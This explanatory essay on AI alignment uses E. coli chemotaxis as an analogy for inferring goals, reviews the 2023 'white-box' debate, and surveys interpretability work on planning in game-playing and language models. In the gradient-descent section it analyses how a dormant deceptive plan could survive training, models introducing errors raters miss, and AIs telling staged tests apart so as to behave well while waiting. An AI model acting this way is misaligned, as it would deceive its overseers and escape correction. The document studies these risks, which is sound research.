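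Other chemicals attracted cells that could get little or nothing from them. Adler tested a mutant strain with faults in all three enzymes that *E. coli* needs to break down galactose, and another strain that lacked the genes for them. Both swam strongly toward galactose, which he had purified in case traces of glucose were attracting them. Normal cells also swam toward chemicals that they could hardly metabolise but that resembled their usual attractants, such as D-fucose, which is galactose without one oxygen atom.

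Another group of mutants digested a chemical normally but were no longer attracted to it, while their responses to most other attractants were intact. Adler inferred that *E. coli* had at least five separate receptors. Experiments with mixtures also suggested separate receptors. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* reports his finding that attractants with similar structures interfered with one another, but those with unrelated structures did not.

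Some mutants swam well but responded to no attractant. Adler and two colleagues described 40 of these in 1967. One ate the serine around it, which created a gradient that its parent strain would have followed, but it swam at random.

### What the tests revealed and what the pathway added

Adler's results show that the attractants are a proxy for food. In ordinary surroundings, anything that fits the galactose receptor is probably galactose, which a normal cell can eat. His experiments separated attractants from food, much as testing an agent with more keys than boxes separated collecting keys from opening boxes. Most of his evidence came from what he put in the tube and how many cells swam into it. He also used mutants, which required changes inside the cell, but he did not know, or need to know, how a receptor affects the flagella.

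The proxy is usually good. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* reports several studies in which the strongest attractants within a chemical class were the ones bacteria preferred to eat. Some bacteria that evolved the ability to digest pollutants also seem to have evolved an attraction to them. But when comparing very different chemicals, Keegstra and colleagues found in a 2022 review only a noisy relation between how strongly a compound attracts bacteria and how much it helps them grow. Serine and aspartate, for example, do little for growth themselves, but they may be a sign that other food is nearby.

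Once biologists had worked out the pathway, they could explain these results and predict others. D-fucose attracts cells because it fits the protein that normally binds galactose, and glycerol doesn't because nothing in the cell detects it. A cell without CheY should be unable to tumble, and a cell that has been in a constant concentration of aspartate for a while should tumble as often as a cell in plain water. Biologists could not have made either prediction from the colony counts. Computer models of the pathway have since reproduced the behaviour of more than 30 mutants that lack some component or make too much of it.

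However, the pathway alone would not have revealed the proxy. Someone who knew every step from receptor to motor, but nothing about what *E. coli* eats, would have no reason to think galactose was standing in for anything. Understanding one pathway also doesn't rule out another. *Bacterial Chemotaxis: Introverted or Extroverted?* describes growing evidence that metabolism influences chemotaxis in various bacteria. It also describes some evidence that metabolism does so in *E. coli*, alongside the receptors Adler studied, so the cell's movements may depend partly on whether it is being fed.

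### Wentworth's test

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, uses the bacterium to challenge anyone with a plan for aligning AI with human values. In *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, he asks the reader to look at four or five *E. coli* cells under a microscope and satisfy the cells' values. The reader stands in for a powerful AI, and the cells for humanity.

In Wentworth's view, a bacterium has certain "frozen-in" values that served reproduction in some environments, and the task is to satisfy those values even in new environments. Wentworth rejects the obvious answer, that the cells want to reproduce as fast as possible, because reproduction is what evolution selected for rather than what the cell itself values. People likewise would not want an AI to maximise their genetic fitness just because evolution favoured it.

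It is surprisingly hard to say what those values are, even with the whole pathway laid out. Here are four candidates, with what a helpful AI would supply in each case:

| What the cell might be after | What the AI would supply | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring | Any digestible food, such as glycerol | The cell would multiply on a food that it never swims toward |
| Being surrounded by attractant | A constant concentration of aspartate | It would adapt, then tumble as often as it did without any |
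| A rising concentration of attractant | More and more D-fucose | It would keep swimming up the gradient and could starve |
| Low CheA activity | A drug that blocks CheA | It would swim straight past its food |

Each candidate goal fits how a healthy cell behaves where food and attractants are found together. Biologists can predict what the cell would do in all four cases, but those predictions don't show which case, if any, would give the cell what it wants.

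A commenter under Wentworth's post proposed a way to read a bacterium's values from its chemistry. Researchers would isolate each of the cell's 1,000 to 4,000 proteins and list what it does. Any effect that ten or more proteins produce independently would count as something the cell values. Effects with many causes but few further consequences would be its final goals, and the rest would be means to them. The idea is reasonable, since we could expect a cell to have backup systems for what matters most to it. But the method might miss chemotaxis, because *E. coli* has a single set of the core chemotaxis proteins, and most of them do different jobs. The commenter also acknowledges that the method has to assume that the cell's behaviour reflects its values.

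### Objections to the test

Wentworth anticipates the objection that bacteria have no consistent values and just execute a few simple algorithms. He answers that humans don't have consistent values either. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake has conflicting desires, while a bacterium may have no desires at all. One commenter compared asking what a bacterium would want if it were superintelligent to asking the same about a rock, and suggested mice as a better test. Another wrote that a correct procedure for finding out what a system desires should return no answer when applied to *E. coli*.

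Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments. Someone could show him several slightly wiser versions of himself, and he could try to work out which best captured his real values. The version he chose could then do the same. People can at least begin this process, though it might eventually stall or produce crazy results. Because *E. coli* can't begin it, he thinks the difficulty of helping a bacterium is little evidence about whether the process would work for humans.

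Someone replying to his comment concedes that a bacterium is useless for testing methods that depend on reflection, but argues that if we lack the tools to think about the values of a single cell, we presumably also lack the tools to tell whether Christiano's process would arrive at what humans value. That seems too strong, because people could check some of the steps themselves by asking whether each change seemed like an improvement. The argument is fair for the later steps, when the wiser versions have reasons that the original person can no longer follow.

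Other commenters pointed out that humans can answer an AI's questions. The reply was that communication is part of the problem for both humans and bacteria. A person might type yes or no, and a bacterium might swim up one of two channels on a chip. But Adler's experiments already gave *E. coli* choices like this, and the results didn't rule out any of the four candidates in the table. Like a human, a language model can reply in a sentence when a developer asks what it wants, but the reply may not be true. One commenter noted that even people's explanations of their own actions are often rationalisations.

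### From equations to goals

Wentworth returned to the bacterium in episode 15 of AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, this time using *E. coli* as an analogy for an AI. He says biologists routinely describe the cell as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions to achieve good things. But their models are systems of equations for how concentrations change, and they have no method for deriving goals or world models from those equations. He says that studying the equations is "very much like looking at the inside of a neural net". In both cases, people have a strong intuition that the system is trying to do something but cannot connect that intuition to the details.

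In the interview, Wentworth describes a molecule on the cell's surface that gains phosphate groups when it detects sugar and loses them at a steady rate, with the number falling back to normal if the sugar level stays high. This wrongly combines two processes. *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* explains that attractants suppress CheA, which reduces the amount of phosphate that reaches CheY. Methyl groups, not phosphate groups, accumulate on the receptors, and they remain there while the attractant is present, which is how CheA's activity returns to normal. Wentworth also said *E. coli* has 30,000 genes, which the published transcript corrects to about 4,400.

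These mistakes do not affect his argument and even illustrate it. He had the chemistry partly backwards but still described what the cell seems to be after as any biologist would. His description must have come from watching where the cells go, or from knowing that they need food, rather than from the details of the mechanism.

Wentworth attributes part of the difficulty to size, saying that the models are huge and that nobody can understand them by looking at the low-level dynamics. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* mentions a model with 158 equations, but it adds that one or two equations can often describe the signalling that controls the cell's movement. The simplified model given earlier has only one equation and is easy to follow. It contains a concentration and a memory, but still no term for what the cell wants. A much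 smaller or better understood network might pose the same problem.

For world models, biologists may be closer to what Wentworth is asking for. The University of Tokyo's *E. Coli Calculus* compares the accepted biochemical model with the best possible way to detect a change in concentration from noisy measurements, and reports that the two are mathematically equivalent. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that the cell estimates whether conditions are improving. It doesn't do the same for claims about the cell's goal, because a method is optimal only for a particular task, and the researchers specified the task. The same estimate of the gradient would be just as useful to a cell that swam away from sugar.

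The same machinery can serve different purposes. According to Caltech, its researchers and colleagues elsewhere imaged the proteins of four other species related to *E. coli* and found two sensory systems of this general type in each. One controls the flagella. The other appears only when the bacterium is starving, and nobody knows what it is for. The team found that *E. coli*'s chemotaxis system evolved from this second system through fairly simple changes to its inputs and outputs. Someone who knew only the parts between the inputs and outputs could not have said whether they were for swimming.

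Wentworth is confident that the equations can be translated into goals. He reasons that the intuition must come from somewhere, so if people can understand the cell intuitively, it must be possible to understand it mathematically. But the intuition may depend partly on facts about more than the cell itself. Biologists know that *E. coli* needs food, that its ancestors survived by finding it, and that galactose is usually edible. A mathematical account might need these facts too, in which case it could not be derived from the equations alone.

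### Function and agency

*E. coli* has a goal under the looser mechanistic definition described earlier, because Adler's mutants show that its goal can be separated from the process that pursues it. Damage to one receptor removes one attraction and leaves the others, while damage further along the pathway removes them all. The receptors therefore determine what the cell swims toward, and the rest of the pathway controls the swimming. This is a goal only in a thin sense, since a receptor's shape determines what attracts the cell without representing food or anything else as worth having. The cell has no inner goal, because it doesn't predict the outcomes of its actions and choose among them.

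Philosophers of biology often separate function from agency in cases like this. A part's function is, roughly, what it did for an organism's ancestors that led natural selection to preserve it. A heart's function is to pump blood, and nobody infers that the heart wants anything. Agency belongs to the whole organism. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, describe it as a capacity to react to changes in the environment in goal-driven ways, and ask whether it is real in bacteria and plants or only a useful fiction. The function of chemotaxis is to bring cells to better surroundings, and it could have this function whether or not the cell is an agent.

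Researchers disagree about whether bacteria are also agents. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, connect agency to goal-directedness through the way a system's levels control one another. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, thinks the debate wrongly assumes that agency requires cognition, which leaves a choice between treating bacteria as automata and crediting them with full-blown thought. He instead proposes an account based on the organism's relation to its environment. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, reject the claim that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology and natural selection cannot explain, arguing that current biology does not support it. They seem to have the better case for chemotaxis, because the pathway explains the cell's movements and natural selection explains the pathway, leaving little for agency to explain.

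Even a system with more obvious preferences may have no single goal to find. Wentworth's other example in the interview is a financial market in which nobody can make a guaranteed profit. In general, such a market doesn't act like a single trader with fixed preferences. Suppose its traders go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. They may end up willing to swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on the trades along the way, because those trades determine whether the traders who prefer Apple or those who prefer Google have more money.

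If an AI system is like *E. coli* in this respect, researchers might understand its workings very well and still be able to report only its function. For a bacterium, knowing the function is informative because evolutionary history provides separate evidence about what the pathway is for. Researchers can likewise learn from a network's training what its parts contributed to the score, but not which of several equally high-scoring goals the network has.

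## What do "white-box" and "black-box" mean in this debate?

Calling a language model a "white box" can mean that its developers can compute a useful change to every weight, or that they understand how the weights produce what the model writes. Developers can do the first but understand little of the second. In 2023 several researchers argued about whether such models are white boxes while using the term in different senses. Biologists are in nearly the opposite position with *E. coli*. They can explain how it finds sugar almost protein by protein, but they can't compute how every part of the cell should change to make it do something else.

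### The 2023 exchange

Nora Belrose, who studied the insides of networks at the research group EleutherAI, set out what she called the white box argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Brains are black boxes, she wrote, because we can observe almost none of what goes on in them. Electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, and scanners pick up only rough correlates of their activity, such as blood flow. She called networks white boxes because "we have full read-write access to their internals". Her main example of what this allows was gradient descent, which nobody can run on a brain. Later that year she and Pope repeated the argument in the essay *AI is easy to control*, where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

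Soares replied after skimming the essay. He agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but said this is very far from understanding what they do, and that research into this is slow. He also expected people who looked inside AI systems to learn how to make them more capable before learning how to make them safe. Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood his point, which was that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation does, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works.

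The mistake was easy to make because "read-write access" sounds like a claim about looking inside, and Belrose's first post had also said that people can analyse a network however they want at essentially no cost. A commenter had warned her in September that the phrase would make people misunderstand each other. Belrose answered that calling networks black boxes was confusing too, and that she was trying to get people out of that habit. But she agreed with Pope about what the argument rests on. She called her own research into the insides of networks "icing on the cake" and thought that cheap gradient-based training was enough to align AI well.

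Byrnes had argued with Belrose about the words a couple of months earlier. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he asked everyone to stop using both of them and offered two facts that he hoped all sides could accept:

- If a language model reliably writes "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to give a satisfying explanation of why it doesn't write "banana". If an aeroplane reliably pitches left in thin air, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly.
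- Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights. Nobody can do this even with a mouse, which has far too many neurons to measure and control at once.

Byrnes thinks neither fact is enough on its own to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI. His two facts are a better starting point than the terms "white-box" and "black-box", but the second combines two abilities that do not always go together, viewing a network's parts and computing how to improve them.

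### Three meanings of "white-box"

White-box optimisation means improving a system with gradients computed through its internal parts. The method that computes them, called backpropagation, starts from the error and works backwards. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by one weight and the result by another, so that h = w1 × x and y = w2 × h. With x = 2, w1 = 1 and w2 = 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. The slopes for the weights follow by multiplication:

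∂L/∂w2 = −8 × h = −16

∂L/∂w1 = −8 × w2 × x = −48

Raising w1 slightly therefore reduces the error three times as fast as raising w2 by the same amount. Someone who could see only inputs and outputs would have to change each weight a little and run the network again to find this out. A billion weights would take a billion extra runs, whereas backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs. The calculation is the same whatever the weights do, so it can be done without understanding them.

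Natural selection has nothing like this and depends on useful mutations arising. A breeder chooses among the animals that happen to be born. A parent can praise or punish, but the child's brain makes the changes. Belrose points out that the brain's own reward system adjusts neural circuits directly, which she considers a crude white-box method, and adds that "when it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system". When Byrnes says he does not know how to interpret that sentence, Belrose explains that developers update the AI's circuits directly, which a parent cannot do with a child's.

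However, developers can usually compute gradients only within the network. When a person rates an answer, nobody can compute how a small change to the wording would have changed that person's opinion. Instead, the model typically generates several answers, people rate them, and developers use gradients to make the better-rated answers more likely. Answers the model never generates get no rating. This method is white-box with respect to the model but black-box with respect to the person.

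White-box access means being able to read and change a network's weights and activations. Belrose uses compiled computer code as an example of access without white-box optimisation. Even if you could read and edit every byte of a terabyte of code, you would find it hard to make the program do what you want, because there is no gradient to guide the changes. Given a trillion network weights instead, she says she could fine-tune the network (train it further for a particular purpose) to do many things.

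Access lets developers copy a system, restore it to an earlier state, and repeat an experiment with one thing changed. They can also plant a goal in a model and see whether other researchers can find it. Parents can't rerun a moment with a child to try a different response. Byrnes notes that this advantage shrinks for an AI that keeps learning as it works, since even reading a newspaper would make it a different system from the one researchers tested. Belrose replied that researchers could let copies learn in various environments and test those too. That would help, but they would have to guess which experiences matter.

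Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal parts produce a behaviour and how, well enough to predict what changing them would do. Biologists have this kind of understanding of chemotaxis, and Soares took Belrose and Pope to be claiming it. *Glass box learners want to be black box* uses "glass box" for some people's hope of getting it by writing intelligence as a clean program, with comments that explain each rule. The programmers would understand the program because they wrote it, whereas gradient descent produces a network without any such explanation.

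| Case | Gradients through the parts | Reading and changing the parts | Knowing how the parts produce behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection and humans | No | Only random changes to genes | No |
| A breeder and a line of dogs | No | No | Very little |
| A parent and a child | No | No | Very little |
| Biologists and *E. coli* chemotaxis | No | Partly, for example by removing a gene | Nearly complete |
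| Developers and a language model | Yes | Yes, every weight and activation | Partial at best |

Belrose and Pope also use the comparison with parents to argue that AI should be easier to shape than children. Most children grow up reasonably kind and absorb much of their culture's values, although their parents have only black-box methods. Developers also have white-box methods, so they should get better results. Byrnes objects that parents deserve little of the credit, which he thinks is almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. In his view, children become kind mainly because evolution gave them drives towards compassion and fitting in. Nobody knows how those drives work, so nobody could yet build them into an AI. If he is right, the way ordinary children turn out is weak evidence of how well black-box methods work on a mind without such drives, and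 the argument that white-box methods must do even better has no good evidence for its premise.

### Would gradient descent dismantle a hidden plan?

Belrose and Pope drew a bolder conclusion from white-box optimisation. If an AI is secretly planning to kill you, Belrose wrote, gradient descent "will notice this and almost surely make it less likely" to do so. She reasoned that gradient descent tends to find the simplest solution that performs well, and that plotting murder does not help an AI earn good feedback. The later essay, which Byrnes quotes, adds that training can dismantle the plot's circuitry and turn it into "circuits that directly improve performance".

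This works for some plans. If the plotting sometimes affects the AI's answers and people rate those answers badly, the weights behind it have a slope and training will change them. The same is true if a slight change to those weights would improve the answers in some other way. Every activation enters the calculation, as Belrose says, but the resulting slopes contain no information about what an activation means or what it would lead to in another situation, so it is misleading to say that gradient descent notices a plan.

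A single unit is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose part of a network collects evidence that training is over, and t is the strength of that evidence. The unit computes h = max(0, t − 10), which is zero unless t is above 10, and adds v × h to the output y, where v is 5. During training, t never goes above 3. The slope of the loss with respect to v is then

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂y × h = 0

The weights that affect only this unit also have a slope of zero, because changing them slightly leaves h at zero. After a million steps of ordinary gradient descent, v is still 5. If t later reaches 12, the unit adds 10 to the output. Engineers call a unit that is always at zero "dead" and usually regard it as wasted space.

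The example also counts against the claim about reuse. The unit could be useful if someone rebuilt it, but gradient descent follows only the slope at the current weights, and no slight change to the unit's own weights helps. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* uses the same fact in favour of gradient descent. It considers a system that tries to protect part of itself by making the loss jump if training alters that part. This fails because the slope contains no information about the jump. Training alters the part anyway, the loss jumps, and further training repairs the damage. A system would therefore find it hard to deter changes this way, but it would not need to do so to keep a plan that never affected the loss.

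If h were slightly above zero on the training inputs, training could shrink v, though perhaps slowly. Suppose h is 0.01 on every training input, the rest of the network is fixed and otherwise correct, and the loss is half the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step reduces v by one part in 100,000, so v takes about 69,000 steps to halve. If the rest of the network can change too, it might learn to cancel the small error first, and v would then stop shrinking.

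Training can also damage a dormant plan by accident. A real plan would involve many weights, most of which would probably have other uses too. For example, an AI that meant to deceive people would need to know about people, and training constantly adjusts that knowledge. The adjustments might break the plan, leave it intact or make it more effective, because a plan that has no effect in training doesn't affect the loss. The penalty for large weights mentioned earlier can also erode a dormant plan. If it shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 at each step, a weight with no other slope loses 1 per cent of its size in 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and 63 per cent in 100,000 steps. If the weight is also useful for something else, its slope counteracts the shrinking.

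Natural selection can be better than plain gradient descent at removing unused parts. Mutations damage genes whether or not an animal uses them, which is partly why many cave fish have lost their sight. Plain gradient descent leaves a weight unchanged when the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is exactly zero.

A hidden goal might help in training, since an AI that wanted to keep it would have a reason to score well. The goal would be part of what produced the good answers, so training could strengthen it. Pope would reply that networks favour short chains of computation. In a network with 12 layers, a circuit that needs six consecutive layers can start at any of seven layers, while one that needs all 12 can start only at the first. More settings of the weights therefore produce the shorter circuit. Reasoning from a secret goal to a good answer presumably takes more steps than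 producing the answer directly, so training would be less likely to arrive at a network that reasons this way.

That is a reason to think hidden goals are less likely to form, but it does not show that training would remove one that had formed. It also depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. In an example from Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a model learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and researchers then swap the colours. The model always sorts by colour, although sorting by shape would have worked just as well in training. This supports Belrose's view that such biases can be strong and regular, but a strong bias can still favour the wrong solution, as it would here if the researchers had wanted the model to sort by shape.

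Byrnes tests the argument against people. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and millions of other thoughts need not overwrite it. He concludes that the argument fails for human brains, and guesses that this is because the brain changes desires mainly by temporal-difference learning. This method adjusts how good a situation seems according to what follows it, and he considers it much cruder than gradient descent. Belrose asks in reply why anyone would expect the reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knows that it doesn't. Her first question is a good one, because a desire that never affects behaviour may give the reward system nothing to correct. But a plan that never affects training could also give gradient descent nothing to correct.

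Belrose herself allowed for a similar possibility in an earlier comment, that fine-tuning might leave the original model intact underneath, where it could still do harm. She suggested having the fine-tuned model write a large amount of text and training a fresh network on it, though she admitted that this would take a lot of computing power. The fresh network would inherit no hidden circuits, and it could hardly copy a plan that left no trace in the text. But starting again would be unnecessary if gradient descent reliably removed hidden circuits and plans. The new network could also develop a hidden goal of its own.

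To measure how well further training removes a plan, a commenter under Belrose's post proposed training a model to betray others in a simulated world, then counting how many rounds of training on new data it takes to remove the betrayal. Another commenter replied that the tools of the time could not reliably distinguish a model that had become trustworthy from one that had only learned to behave in that environment. The result would probably depend on whether the new data included the situations that used to trigger betrayal.

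Sam Marks, an AI researcher, accepted much of the optimists' case in a comment under Byrnes's post. He agreed that developers have advantages that parents lack, that evolution is a misleading analogy in many respects, and that gradient descent makes it harder for a system to hold on to thinking that does not help its score. He was more worried about the score itself. If people reward answers that look good to them, a capable system might learn to introduce errors they will not catch. It might also learn to care about the thumbs-up button rather than the person pressing it, since the two always go together in training and are about equally simple for a system that understands both. He thought such problems might appear suddenly, because tricking people earns a reward only once a system is good at it.

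In Marks's examples, white-box optimisation works as intended. Training follows the slope of the score and strengthens the weights that produce convincing errors, because those errors raise the score. More precise optimisation makes this problem worse unless the developers also improve how they score outputs.

### Where this leaves the evolution argument

White-box optimisation can correct a visible fault much faster than selection among random mutations could, but it cannot distinguish between goals that earn the same score, as the example with two weights and sweet food showed. Pope's reply to Soares is therefore a fair objection to the claim that gradient descent shapes a network as clumsily as natural selection shaped people, but it gives no reason to expect that the network will learn the intended goal.

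White-box access is more relevant to the prediction that the gap will widen as an AI's abilities grow. Developers can test copies of an AI in new situations and adjust it in response, which nobody could do with our ancestors, but only if they can stage the situations that matter. Soares doubts they can, because a capable AI would have many ways to tell a real opportunity from a staged one. He also thinks good behaviour so far proves little, just as the fact that squirrels reproduce well and have not invented birth control does not show what much cleverer squirrels would do.

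Different goals may produce the same behaviour, and mechanistic understanding could help distinguish between them. A researcher who found an inner goal in a network would not have to wait for a new situation to reveal it. A language model might have such a goal, although *E. coli* does not.

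## Has looking inside networks revealed what they are after?

Researchers have found something that looks like a target or a plan inside a few trained networks. The clearest cases are small networks that play games, where the possible goals are few and easy to see on the board. In language models, researchers have found plans that span a single line of verse. They have tested tools for finding hidden goals mostly on models in which someone had planted one.

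### Cheese in a maze

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper on agents that pursue proxies, included a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

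Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, began with the network's behaviour. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, and used three distances to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the predictions even after they accounted for the number of steps along the corridors. This distance should not affect an efficient route, because the network cannot move through walls. The network seems more likely to head for the cheese when it is close by in the image.

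They then looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers moved when the cheese moved. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes if the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

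Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network past the real cheese to a different part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured the network's average per-step probability of going straight to a square they chose. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting actual cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found. Edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

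The researchers identified circuits for the cheese, which the network's developers wanted it to pursue. They did not identify a circuit for the corner, although the network's tendency to head for the corner was what made it worth studying. There may be no such circuit, since a habit of moving up and right would produce much the same behaviour without representing the corner. The researchers also found the cheese channels by looking for cheese, so with a network whose goal nobody had guessed, they would not have known which pictures to compare.

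### Plans for pushing boxes

A network can track the position of cheese without planning how to reach it, so the puzzle game Sokoban is a better place to look for plans. The player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares, but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Unlike PlaNet, the agent with a separate planner, the Sokoban networks that researchers have studied contain no built-in model of the game. Their developers trained them with a large reward for solving a puzzle and a small penalty for each step.

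Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for such sequences they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe guessed whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. It gave each possible answer k a score

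l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 activations at that square and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe had learned for that answer. The highest score was the probe's guess. A second probe did the same for the agent's own movements.

The probes predicted future moves far better than similar probes given only the board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

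A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore tried writing a plan into the network by adding w_k to the activations at chosen squares:

g ← g + w_k

The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the list for "never" to squares on the short route, and the list for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. With these edits in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way round in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way round in 80.6 per cent. Adding random lists of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively. In the first layer, the edits to the box's route worked only 56.2 per cent of the time.

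In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without a probe. Of its 96 channels, 59 store future moves directly. One channel, for instance, has high values at squares from which a box will be pushed right. When they erased what these 59 channels carried over from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a fall of 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of channels does not explain the difference.

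They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

1. Some weights respond to the appearance of boxes and targets, and mark the first squares of possible routes next to them.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it.
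4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

This explanation lets researchers predict what changing the weights will do. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes tended to fade before they were complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board. They found the same main parts in four other networks, but could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the one they studied closely.

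### Is a plan a goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser because it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. They also report a small gap between that objective and the training reward. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 in training, but the strength of a route in the path channels does not depend on its length. The network prefers short routes because routes grow from both ends, and the ends of a short route meet sooner. Knowing this, the researchers could get the network to take the longer of two routes.

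The case for an inner goal is stronger for this network than for the others described so far. It represents where the boxes will go, drops routes that would fail, and moves accordingly. The case is weaker on evaluation, because nobody has found a part of the network that compares finished boards and rates those with every box on a target higher. Targets cause the network to start routes, and obstacles cause it to end them. Someone who objected to the word "goal" could say that the network represents routes and is built so that these usually lead to targets.

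The plan also doesn't show which of several goals the network has, because in training every square that looked like a target was one. But the weights that start routes respond to how a target looks, so the network would presumably plan a route to anything with the same colours, even if reaching it earned no reward. This prediction about a new situation comes from the mechanism and could not have been made from the network's success in training. Biologists could likewise predict *E. coli*'s response to a chemical the cell had never met, but they found no accompanying representation of a future outcome.

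Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban papers, said in an interview with Filan that he thinks Sokoban favours planning more than mazes do. An agent in a maze can head up and to the right and correct its mistakes, but a wrong push in Sokoban often can't be undone. He also expects most trained networks to have several drives, such as a drive to go right, rather than one goal.

Garriga-Alonso originally hoped to catch dangerous plans in larger models without understanding everything else in them. A planner has to compare possible futures, so somewhere it should compute a number for each and act on the highest. Researchers could search for that pattern. Filan objected that an agent that just liked waving its left arm could score its actions in the same way, so the pattern would not reveal a long-term goal. Garriga-Alonso answered that a network would probably store such short-term preferences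 as ready-made skills. But he had begun to doubt the approach because an AI that wants something and realises it must seem well behaved to get it needs only a short chain of reasoning, which might not involve comparing futures. Filan replied that getting past complicated safeguards later might still take a lot of planning. If both are right, researchers would find it easier to detect an AI that is carrying out a plan against them than one that is behaving well while it waits.

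### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models are much larger, and their possible goals are much harder to list. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, arrives at particular answers. To do this, they followed the influence of features, patterns of activation associated with a recognisable concept.

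In one of their examples, the model completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and not only when it reached the rhyme. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, when they removed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

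The model represents in advance that the line will end with "rabbit", and this representation affects its choice of earlier words. Ending with "rabbit" therefore counts as an inner goal on the definition used here, though it lasts for only a few words. It is not evidence either way about whether the model pursues anything from one conversation to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an explanation in terms of weights, like theirs, applies to every input. The planning does not seem unique to Haiku, since *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar circuits in other language models.

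The example also shows that a system can learn to plan even when its training objective does not include planning. Choosing a rhyme early presumably helps a language model predict the next word of a poem, because poets also choose rhymes early.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

Tracing features for each answer is slow. A quicker tool, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer and scores them against the model's vocabulary, as though that layer were the last. If h is the list of activations and W is the table of weights that the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

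scores = W h

Middle layers may not represent a word the way the last layer does. Suppose a model has two activations in each layer, and in the last layer the first stands for "gold" and the second for "silver". If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, a model with the activations (0.2, 3) in a middle layer will probably output "gold", even though reading that layer like the last one would give "silver".

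The Jacobian lens corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, and uses the result, a table J, to translate the activations first:

scores = W J h

In the example, J swaps the numbers back and the lens outputs "gold". At the last layer there is nothing to translate, so the two lenses give the same output. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the tool as finding the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize".

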